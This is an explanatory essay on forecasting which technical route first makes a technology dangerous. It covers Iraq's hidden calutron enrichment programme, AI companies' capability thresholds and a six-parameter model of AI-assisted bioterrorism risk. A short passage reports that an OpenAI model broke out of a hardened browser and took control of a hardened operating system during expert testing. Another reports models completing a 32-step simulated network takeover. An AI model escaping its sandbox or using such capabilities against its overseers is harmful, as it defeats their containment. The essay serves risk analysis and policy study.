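# Forecasting which technical route first makes a technology dangerous, and how the capability then spreads

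## What a route forecast predicts, and how to word the question

A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. Nuclear physics gives electricity and bombs, and virology gives vaccines and, potentially, weapons. There is often more than one technical route from such a technology to a dangerous capability, and defences that fit one route can miss another entirely. Inspectors who count the spent fuel at a nuclear reactor will notice if a government takes some to extract plutonium, one of the two main bomb materials. But counting fuel won't help them detect the same government enriching uranium, the other material, in a building elsewhere. Iraq did this in the 1980s, using a method that few outsiders were watching for. Forecasters therefore try to predict which route will succeed first, when, and who will have the capability afterwards.

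Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90% for weapons. Centrifuges, magnets and lasers can all enrich uranium.

A forecast can be right about the route, the date or the later holders and wrong about the rest. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a certain government will produce bomb-grade uranium with centrifuges by 2032, and that two neighbours will follow within five years. The government succeeds in 2031, but with lasers, and twenty years later no neighbour has followed. The forecast was right about the date, but inspectors who trusted it spent those years looking for the wrong equipment, and allies prepared for a regional arms race that never came. It helps to name these parts of a forecast separately. First arrival is the moment when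 any route first reaches the capability. Spread, or diffusion, is the passage of the capability from its first holder to others.

### Terms from AI and biology

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training the program on data. Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, so developers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and modify, so users can remove its refusals and nobody can recall the copies.

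Many specialists doubt that a published method is enough to make a biological weapon, largely because written instructions do not carry tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice. How much this matters is contested. Righetti (2025) interviewed specialists for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Some thought that even a trained biologist would struggle to reproduce a known virus outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could manage with online courses. Many of the case studies behind the first view date from the 1980s and 1990s, and laboratory methods have become simpler since.

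Uplift is how much a tool raises people's success at a task, compared with people who don't have the tool. If 1% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 11% succeed with an AI model as well, the uplift can correctly be reported as ten percentage points or as an elevenfold increase, but the two figures leave very different impressions.

No one can ethically test whether a model would help somebody start an epidemic, so evaluators rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as test scores. Proxies can change a lot while the capability hardly changes. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a leading model scored about 52% on a virology test on which experts score about 22%. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran trials closer to the real task, measuring how much AI help improved people's laboratory protocols. Scores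 rose 1.82-fold with one model and 1.97-fold with a later one, but evaluators judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so that decline may be noise.

### What a scorable question has to name

Any forecast starts with a question that two people will score the same way even if they predicted different answers. The question has to name an actor, the actor's resources, a level of harm, a date, and the evidence that will settle it. If any of these is missing, people end up arguing about different events.

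The wording of a question can change the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, it was 2116. Framing the question differently while keeping the same definition moved answers by ten to fifteen years. A capability, its deployment and its effect on society are different things to forecast, so a question has to be about only one of them.

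**Actor and resources.** When a technology becomes dangerous depends on who is using it and what resources they have. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion on biological weapons and the United States about $700 million, so biology became dangerous in the hands of large states well back in the twentieth century. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with perhaps $60 million to spend on weapons of mass destruction, failed several times with biological agents and turned to the nerve gas sarin. For one person with a doctorate in laboratory biology, Righetti puts the chance of making a known virus under good laboratory conditions at about 20%; for someone with only a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (a "science graduate" below), about 1%. The question "When will biology become dangerous?" therefore has at least three answers, depending on the actor.

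Question-writers easily forget that time is a resource too. In a survey that Righetti draws on, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Righetti also estimates that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles, so a tool that helps only people who persist for a year would help very few.

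**Harm.** Righetti counts an epidemic only if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and were the deadliest biological attack in the 1970 to 2019 terrorism data that Righetti cites. A forecaster thinking of those letters and one thinking of a pandemic are answering different questions, so their forecasts can differ even if they don't disagree.

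**Date and evidence** go together in a forecast question, as a case from the summer of 2026 shows. Under OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its coming model Astra was at this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it was, after experts had watched the model break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview*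 (2026).

Someone who bet on "a Critical model by the end of August 2026" wins if the developer only has to be unable to rule out that a model is Critical, but loses if the developer has to confirm it. They also lose if the question is about public use, and miss the deadline by more than two days, because OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

### The thresholds AI companies use

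OpenAI's Critical level is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises to keep filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security controls in place once its models reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Capability thresholds are the closest AI has to official route-forecast questions. The table paraphrases the wording that Anterola and colleagues compare, from policies that Anthropic issued in April 2026, Google DeepMind in September 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025.

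| Domain | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds towards weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that lets novices create known threats |
| Biology, upper level | Significant help to threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, towards damage far beyond COVID-19 | None | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle alone |
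| Cyber | None | Uplift with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | High: automates whole operations against reasonably defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: the two conditions given earlier |
| AI research | Doubles the rate of AI progress, plausibly through automation | AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates | Delivers a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

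The three companies' thresholds are most alike at the lower biological level, where all three have in mind an actor with few resources or very little training. Even there, they agree mostly in wording. OpenAI describes what the model can do compared with the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind describes the harm that follows, so a model could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic found its own wording hard to apply. In April 2026 it acknowledged that, on a literal reading of its upper threshold, many existing models already gave "significant help". It revised that threshold on 26 May, and a further version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

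This looseness is widespread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the threshold used a word like "severe" without a measurable condition to score a forecast against.

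The differences have affected how developers respond to their models' capabilities. In April 2026, evaluators ran two new models on the same cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks, with 32 steps from entry to full takeover. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classed it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed them in six of ten, but no action followed under Anthropic's policy because it had no cyber threshold.

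### Converting thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies. For misuse, their shared unit is expected harm per year. For each type of attack they multiply three things:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They work this out with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences across all types of attack. A final multiplier reflects how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for open access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights, since users can copy and alter them.

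A publicly accessible model at the level of Mythos Preview would add an estimated $68 billion or so a year in cybercrime harm to a worldwide baseline of roughly $500 billion. Restrictions would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the added harm below $1 billion. The researchers say plainly that most of the inputs are their own judgements, and the baseline alone could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, whereas the companies' thresholds describe break-ins at hardened targets. The $1 billion benchmark also comes from a law about single incidents, while the $68 billion is a year's total. The calculation is useful for showing which quantities matter, but it does not locate the threshold.

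Anterola and colleagues' actual cyber trigger is simpler and does not depend on the dollar figures. A model crosses it by completing the 32-step network once within a fixed computing budget. They require the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to guard against a lucky run, but a single success is enough to meet that requirement. The chance of crossing the trigger therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that completes the network 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Anterola and colleagues ask evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance, and any forecasting question that borrows their trigger should state it.

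For biology they set no trigger yet, because they could find no test that outside groups have validated, that covers the whole path from idea to attack, and that leaves room for better models to score higher. They instead specify conditions for a later trigger. It would be met when simulations give at least a one-in-ten chance that AI multiplies an attacker's overall success by some agreed factor, such as two, and only if the gain comes at the bottlenecks, the steps that take longest or fail most often. Gains in planning and background reading would not count, because models are already near the maximum there and attackers still fail at later steps. When an attacker must pass every step, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so it shrinks quickly as steps are added. Having several ways to pass a step raises the chance of passing it. Three independent ways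 with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance together, so an analyst who considers only one of them will underestimate the risk.

For AI research, they measure speed instead of harm, and their trigger is progress at five times the historical trend for at least three months. Anthropic's threshold is double the rate for a year, which yields one extra year of progress. Three months at five times the rate yields the same amount, because it fits 15 months of progress into three. Mythos Preview is an example. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models rose from 145 to 161 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year against an earlier trend of 16.4. That is 2.7 times the trend, well short of five. Someone who remembered Anthropic's threshold only as "double the rate" would have declared it crossed, but it also requires that the faster rate last a full year and that automation plausibly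 explain the change.

### A six-parameter model of bioterrorism

Righetti works in the other direction, from a test result to deaths. The model covers only what Righetti calls the lone wolf scenario, in which one to five people, acting for no state or organisation, try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti calculates expected deaths per year by multiplying six parameters, which are estimated separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for science graduates and for everyone else with enough money for the equipment.

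| Parameter | Baseline (PhDs / graduates / others) | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | unchanged |
| Share who could make a known virus in a good laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles and avoid detection | 67% / 26% / 26% | unchanged |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
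| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| **Result: people able to do it** | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| **Result: chance of an epidemic per year** | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| **Result: expected deaths per year** | 2,000 | 14,000 |

(Righetti's own tables label the third row as the share "caught or stopped", but the figures are success rates. The results come from simulations that draw each parameter from a range. Multiplying the central values does not reproduce them: it gives about 124,000 capable people at baseline instead of 89,000, and roughly twice the expected deaths in both columns.)

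The right-hand column assumes that AI passes two tests. In a randomized trial, AI help raises the share of science graduates who complete the laboratory work within three months by ten percentage points. Researchers have since tried to measure this kind of uplift in a wet-lab trial of novices. In a second trial, graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

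With AI coaching, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable belong to groups whose members rarely try. On the model's central values, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model. With coaching, their share falls to about a fifth and science graduates account for some 60%, so a government that watched university laboratories would miss most of the risk.

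Changing one parameter alone raises expected deaths far less than changing both. If only the graduates' laboratory success rises, from 1% to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. Graduates account for about 400 of the 2,000 deaths in the baseline, so a tenfold increase in their part adds about 3,600. If only their willingness to try rises, from 0.03 to 1 per million, the total stays below 33,000. If both rise, it passes 100,000, because a tenfold and a 33-fold increase multiply to a more than 300-fold increase. Righetti thinks success and willingness could well rise together, because people may be more tempted by a weapon once they believe they can make it.

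In a further scenario, AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic rises to 30% and the death toll of an epidemic to 10 million. Expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, an increase that anyone tracking only the number of capable people would miss.

The totals are uncertain. The 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and from 0.15% to almost 13% with AI coaching. The weakest input is the number of people who would try, which Righetti had to infer from evidence such as the rate of assassination attempts on US presidents. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model. Their typical answers were close to Righetti's, at 0.1% rising to 0.6% with AI coaching, but they had read Righetti's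 estimates first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Their uncertainty grew along the chain, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to about a factor of a thousand for deaths. A question about laboratory success will therefore get tighter answers than one about deaths, but those answers will be less informative about what people fear.

### Rewriting "when will AI enable bioweapons?"

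As it stands the question has no score. "AI" could mean a chatbot, a tool for designing proteins or a robot laboratory. "Enable" could mean any help at all, in which case the answer may be "already", and "bioweapons" covers everything from a poisoned letter to a pandemic. A scorable version is longer and duller:

> By 31 December 2028, will a government AI testing institute or a peer-reviewed journal publish a randomized trial in which access to an AI model helps science graduates without laboratory training complete a set task in an equipped laboratory? The share who complete it within three months must be at least ten percentage points higher with access to the model than with internet access alone. The task must be harmless, and biosecurity specialists must have judged it, before the trial, to be as hard as making a virus that could kill more than 10,000 people. Each group must have at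 least 100 members, and the model's safeguards must be off.

The actor is the science graduate, and the resources are a laboratory, three months and a model without safeguards. If the safeguards were on, the trial would instead measure what the public can get from the model, which is also a fair question. The task is a stand-in for the harmful one, so the answer is only as reliable as the specialists' judgement that the stand-in is hard enough. The group size matters because, on Righetti's figures, 100 people per group would produce about one success without AI and eleven with it, a difference that chance seldom produces. With twenty per group, the expected result would be about zero against two, which chance could more easily produce.

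If nobody runs such a trial by the deadline, the question must also be void rather than count as a "no", because a capability can exist without anyone having measured it. The forecaster can then ask, in the same terms, whether the first successful trial uses a general-purpose model or a specialised biological tool (the route), and how many months pass before an open-weight model gives the same result (the spread).

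## Listing the possible routes, including abandoned ones

Forecasters have to list the possible routes before they can estimate which will come first. The list can start out very long. In 1983 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported "literally hundreds of ideas" for enriching uranium. It cut these to the ten that governments or companies had developed or were researching intensively. Every forecaster has to shorten the list like this, but doing so is risky. Experiments have shown that people rarely notice how much a list leaves out, and nobody watches for a route that was dropped early.

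Four methods help build the list. Each tends to miss something different, so using more than one is worthwhile.

### Working backwards from the capability

Analysts start with what the actor ultimately needs, list what could directly supply it, and repeat this for each item until they reach something the actor already has. For example, a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the actor could make, buy or steal either one, or divert it from civilian use. Making highly enriched uranium requires an enrichment method, so analysts next list the possible methods and what each requires.

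The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons, does this state by state and calls it acquisition path analysis. As the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach* explains, the agency uses the resulting paths to decide what its inspectors should try to establish at each step. Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues (2014), in *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity*, give the four steps that the agency's teams follow:

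1. Gather what is known about the state's past, present and planned nuclear facilities and skills.
2. Identify the technically plausible paths and draw them.
3. Assess each step on each path, including what the state is able to do and what it might do.
4. Estimate how long each path would take.

Analysts miss routes in the first two steps. They begin with what they know about the state, so they leave out any laboratory kept secret from them, and then they draw only the paths they consider plausible. If the whole profession thinks a method is hopeless, nobody draws it or estimates how long it would take.

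### Zwicky's grid

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer, developed morphological analysis in the 1940s and used it to list possible jet engines. The analyst breaks the task into functions, lists the ways to perform each one, forms combinations by taking one option for each function, and strikes out those that cannot work. The method is useful because it produces combinations that nobody has proposed.

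Suppose a capability needs four functions, A to D, and each can be performed in three ways. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. The analyst then prunes them:

| Reason for the cut | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Option A1 cannot work with B3 | 9 | 72 |
| C2 cannot work with D1 | 8 | 64 |
| B2 cannot work with D3 | 9 | 55 |
| This actor cannot obtain A3 | 21 | 34 |
| "Nobody uses C3 any more" | 13 | 21 |

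(An incompatible pair rules out nine combinations, because the other two functions can still vary in 3 × 3 ways. The second row removes only eight because one of its nine has already gone.)

Incompatible pairs are ruled out for every actor. The A3 cut depends on the actor, so a forecaster who turns to a richer one has to restore those 21 combinations. The C3 cut rests on a guess about what people will choose, and it removes more than a third of the remaining routes. The reason for each cut belongs beside it in the finished table, because the cuts otherwise look the same.

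The grid can also be incomplete from the start. If the analyst overlooked a fourth way of performing function A, the grid should have had 108 combinations, and 27 were missing before any pruning began. A grid assumes that every route performs every function, but a thief can skip most of them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards*, a 1977 report for the US Congress, avoided this mistake by covering "Purchase and Theft" in a separate appendix from purpose-built facilities.

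### Trees and red teams

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to study how a missile's launch system might fail. They put the failure at the top, wrote its immediate causes underneath, and joined the causes with "or" if any one was enough and with "and" if all were necessary. They then did the same for each cause until they reached events too basic to break down. An attack tree, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, works the same way with an attacker's goal at the top.

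A route is a set of basic events that achieves the goal and contains no unnecessary events. If a burglar needs a key or a broken lock, and an absent guard, a bribed guard or a disguise, there are 2 × 3 = 6 routes. The tree also shows which steps several routes share, so that one defence can block them all. But analysts usually base the tree on how the designers intended the system to work, so it leaves out routes that go around the system. They also tend to stop expanding a branch once somebody has labelled it negligible, which leaves out everything beneath it.

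A red team is a group that plays the adversary. Its members will often pick the route that everyone already expects, so the organiser forbids it and asks for the best alternative plan that the actor's budget, staff and suppliers would allow. The organiser adds that plan to the list, forbids it as well, and runs the exercise again. Red teams tend to miss old, clumsy methods, because their members usually have the same training as the analysts and people asked to outwit an opponent would rather propose something clever. It helps to include people who have worked on methods that the field has abandoned.

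### How Iraq chose the calutron

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France and that Israel believed would supply plutonium. With that route closed, Iraqi scientists compared ways of enriching uranium. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that they ranked electromagnetic separation first and gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, second. They judged centrifuges too difficult for the time being.

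Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply, so they land apart from the rest. The American wartime project used machines called calutrons to do this, alongside other enrichment methods, to produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States abandoned calutrons for bomb material soon after the war.

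By Albright's account, the Iraqis saw many advantages in the method. The open literature described it well, the main equipment was not on export-control lists, and Iraq could make the prototypes itself. The separators worked independently, so one breakdown would not stop the rest. They also had no fast-moving parts, which suited inexperienced engineers. But the method took a long time to develop, needed a great deal of labour and money, and wasted uranium.

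Jafar Dhia Jafar, who headed the programme, later told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack. He had an interest in blaming Israel, and Iraqi scientists had been looking at enrichment before the bombing. Still, the attack closed a route that inspectors would have monitored and strengthened the case for enrichment, which nobody was watching.

### The discovery in 1991

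UN-mandated inspectors arrived in Iraq in May 1991, after the Gulf War, with powers the IAEA had never had there. Thorne (1992), who led one of the teams, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that an early objective was to trace a suspected centrifuge programme. The inspectors were not looking for calutrons. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, the first team noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fitted the Iraqi explanation that the site made transformers.

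The US military had already bombed Tarmiya without knowing what it was. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, write in their 1992 article *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that wartime analysts thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. An American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Heavy raids destroyed the site only after that.

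The method became known within weeks of the first inspection. A defector who said he was an electrical engineer described a huge electromagnetic project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs that they had buried near their main research centre. People who had worked on the American wartime calutrons studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya and helped interpret the buildings.

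The second team went looking for the discs, which turned out to be parts of magnets. Guards kept the inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and when they got in, they found it empty. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at another camp. While some inspectors argued at the gate, two climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove round the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed the magnets while Iraqi personnel fired shots. On 7 July Iraq declared electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment programmes.

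### How close Iraq was to a bomb

Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq's whole weapons programme involved 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years. Tarmiya alone would have cost an estimated $2 billion to $3 billion, and Iraq was building a copy in the north. The cost figures are rough, as Albright gives only a minimum for enrichment, "more than $1 billion".

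A rival group was working on centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. It had broken away from Jafar's organisation in 1987. Inspectors attributed the split partly to personal conflict and partly to the group's belief that the electromagnetic programme was too slow and would fail. German experts helped the group from 1988, and it acquired export-controlled materials from Western suppliers with little difficulty. A later CIA assessment, *Iraq* (2002), judged that the group had been about to start mass-producing centrifuges when the war began.

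Iraq had a third plan. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, its leaders ordered scientists to use the country's highly enriched research-reactor fuel, which IAEA inspectors were checking twice a year, to build one bomb within six months. Inspectors learned of this crash programme only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in August 1995.

| Route | State of the work in January 1991 | Estimated arrival |
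|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | 8 of 70 planned separators running in Tarmiya's main hall | Enough material in 18 to 30 months (Davis and Kay); 1992 at the earliest, or 1993 or later without partly enriched uranium to start from (Albright) |
| Centrifuges | No operating plant | Enough material after a few more years (Albright); by the mid-to-late 1990s (CIA) |
| Diverted reactor fuel | Several months behind schedule | A device in summer or late 1991 at the earliest (Albright) |

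The two calutron estimates are fairly close, but both assume the machines would have worked. Davis and Kay admit they don't know whether Iraq could have got all 70 running as designed. Iraq had been installing about one a month since January 1990, and at that pace it would have installed the last near the end of 1995. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) digest of IAEA reports, records no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material by any method.

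In July 1991 a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can*, reported that "knowledgeable people" believed Iraq would have tested a bomb before the end of that year. That date was much too early for the calutron route but closer to the truth for the reactor fuel. The fuel would probably have given Iraq its first device, although one too heavy for its missiles. An analyst working backwards from bomb material would have found that route immediately, because the material already existed and its location was on file.

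### A warning from CERN

Davis and Kay call the failure to consider electromagnetic separation "a major prewar intelligence error", and they blame not only intelligence agencies but also independent experts and the IAEA. The Swiss physicist André Gsponer disputes that nobody knew. In 1979 he was working on an experiment with an unusually large magnet at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, when an Iraqi engineer asked a colleague how the magnet was built. Gsponer had been reading about military uses of accelerator technology, and he writes in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he concluded Iraq had decided to enrich uranium electromagnetically, using calutrons.

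Gsponer's fullest accounts date from 1995 and later, when the answer was public. However, *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) reprints a 1995 newspaper article reporting that in 1980 he wrote a paper on the spread of electromagnetic separation and named Iraq in it. He then stopped mentioning Iraq in public, after experts warned him that it could be dangerous for him and his former colleagues.

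Other evidence supports part of the story. The colleague confirmed the visit to the newspaper but thought it insignificant because the information was already in the scientific literature. Albright dates Iraq's first work on related subjects to the 1970s, based on Iraqi documents and on Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected. Hamza also described collecting magnet-design software from CERN. Gsponer cites this as confirmation, but the source, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, warns that Hamza never resolved inconsistencies in his interviews.

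The evidence that Iraq made its decision in 1979 is weaker. Albright places the formal choice in late 1981, after the comparison of methods, and Iraq did not end up using CERN's magnet design. An engineer's questions about magnets in 1979 are at least as consistent with a country exploring several options as with one that had chosen. Gsponer thought calutrons were the only plausible explanation for the questions, but physicists ask about magnets for many reasons, and nobody knows how many similar suspicions proved wrong and were forgotten. His former colleagues were hostile, and Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at CERN, went too far in dismissing his stories of the laboratory's military use as "pure invention".

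Gsponer and his co-authors also suggest that Western governments tolerated the programme because it was useful to them. Their evidence shows that governments could have known about Iraq's interest in calutrons, but it doesn't show that they did.

Documents unrelated to the visit challenge the official account more strongly. In *Non-proliferation Aspects of Commercial Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, Paul Persiani of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States examined whether a state could secretly use calutrons to enrich commercial reactor fuel further. Gsponer quotes Persiani's account of unpublished American studies from the late 1970s, which concluded that this path "could be developed with mature technology by countries pursuing a clandestine weapons program". Persiani's paper appeared after the Gulf War, so it too is a retrospective account. But the Office of Technology Assessment had devoted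 an appendix to electromagnetic separation in 1977, two years before the Iraqi engineer's visit, and the 1983 SIPRI survey also covered it.

### Missing from the list, or listed and dismissed

A route is missing if no forecaster has written it down, and dismissed if someone wrote it down but gave it so little weight that nobody watched for it. Davis and Kay describe Iraq's route as overlooked, but their evidence suggests it was dismissed. They recall that some specialists had always thought the method so unpromising that they found the programme hard to believe even as inspectors were uncovering it.

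A missing route and a dismissed route need different remedies. More search methods and more outsiders may turn up a missing route, and an "anything else" entry leaves room for it in the meantime. That entry would not have helped with Iraq's calutrons, because they were already in the literature. A written reason for dismissing them would have helped, if it included the actors it applied to and the date it was last checked. "Too expensive, for a state that can build diffusion plants, as of 1946" is a sound reason, but it plainly doesn't apply to Iraq in 1981.

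An article for the Middle East Policy Council identifies two assumptions behind the dismissal. Intelligence agencies thought modern surveillance would detect such a large, power-hungry plant early on, and neither the Americans nor the Russians believed any state would choose obsolete technology. These assumptions reinforced each other, because analysts who did not expect calutrons mistook Tarmiya for something else, and as long as they recognised no calutron plant, they had no reason to revise their expectations.

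### What "obsolete" meant

Calutrons became obsolete for the United States because gaseous diffusion produced enriched uranium more cheaply in bulk. That advantage matters much more to a state that wants thousands of warheads than to one that wants a few. Suppose, with invented figures, that an efficient method costs $5 billion to develop and $10 million per bomb, while an old one costs $1 billion to develop and $200 million per bomb. A thousand bombs would cost $15 billion with the efficient method and $201 billion with the old one. Five bombs would cost just over $5 billion with the efficient method and $2 billion with the old one. The old method is cheaper for any arsenal of up to 21 bombs.

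Iraq's choice also depended on what it could obtain. Export controls made equipment for the efficient methods harder to get at any price, and trying to buy it risked attracting attention. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they gave up on gaseous diffusion partly because of this. The calutron's main expense was electricity, which was cheap in Iraq, where large hydroelectric plants stood idle much of the time. The *Los Angeles Times* piece made the point that a less efficient method was better than none.

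The technology had also improved. Thorne points out that critics who called the process obsolete were ignoring 46 years of progress in computers and particle accelerators. Davis and Kay add that the Iraqis used modern electronic controls to keep their separators running more of the time, and that experts had underestimated the method partly because they had not allowed for such gains. Even so, the separators at Tarmiya were well short of their design performance when the war stopped them.

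Thorne advised anyone trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to "not discount any possibility". Taken too far, this advice leads to the opposite mistake. In 2002 the CIA argued that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were suitable for centrifuges. Aluminium would have been a big step back from the materials Iraq had used before 1991, but the agency noted that Iraq had been willing to use outdated enrichment methods before, citing the calutrons. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) reported that specialists at the US Energy Department's laboratories and the IAEA thought the tubes were more likely for short-range rockets. After the invasion of 2003, American-led investigators found no restarted enrichment programme and agreed that rockets were the best explanation. The calutrons were a good reason to keep inefficient centrifuges on the list of possible routes,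 but they were little evidence that these tubes were meant for centrifuges.

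## Estimating which route arrives first

Estimating a date for each route and preparing for the earliest can be badly misleading. The route with the earliest expected date may have no better than an even chance of coming first, and the capability will usually arrive before that date.

Statisticians treat problems like this as competing risks, as when a patient may die of any of several causes and they record whichever comes first. Similarly, any of several technical routes may succeed, and the technology becomes dangerous as soon as one does.

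### The formula

To find the chance that a given route comes first, take each future moment in turn. Multiply the chance that the route arrives at that moment by the chance that no other route has arrived yet, then add up the results over all moments. In symbols:

> P(route i is first) = ∫₀^∞ fᵢ(t) × Πⱼ≠ᵢ Sⱼ(t) dt

Here fᵢ(t) is the arrival density of route i, which is highest when the route is most likely to arrive. Sⱼ(t) is the chance that route j has not arrived by time t, and Π means multiplying these chances together for all the other routes.

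Suppose three routes have hazard rates of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 a year. A hazard rate is the chance per year that a route arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If the rates stay constant, each route's chance of arriving first is its rate divided by the total of 0.20, which gives 50% for the favourite and 30% and 20% for the others. The average wait for the first arrival is 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5 years, compared with 10 years for the favourite alone.

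Unlikely routes can matter when there are many of them. If ten extra routes each had a rate of only 0.01, then half the time at least one of them would arrive before the favourite. This is one reason to keep an entry for unlisted routes.

A constant hazard rate suits a route that depends on a discovery, because five years of failure may leave the researchers no closer. A factory under construction should be nearer completion each year, so forecasters do better with an expected completion date and a range around it.

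### Why uncertain routes often win

Suppose route A is expected to arrive in year 10, with a standard deviation of 1 year, and route B in year 12, with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the arrival times are independent and normally distributed, B's arrival time minus A's has a mean of 2 years and a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1 years. B arrives first when this difference is negative, which happens about 35% of the time. The table shows how much of this chance comes from B's uncertainty alone.

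| Standard deviation of route B | Chance that B is first | Expected first arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | Year 9.9 |
| 2 years | 19% | Year 9.8 |
| 5 years | 35% | Year 8.8 |

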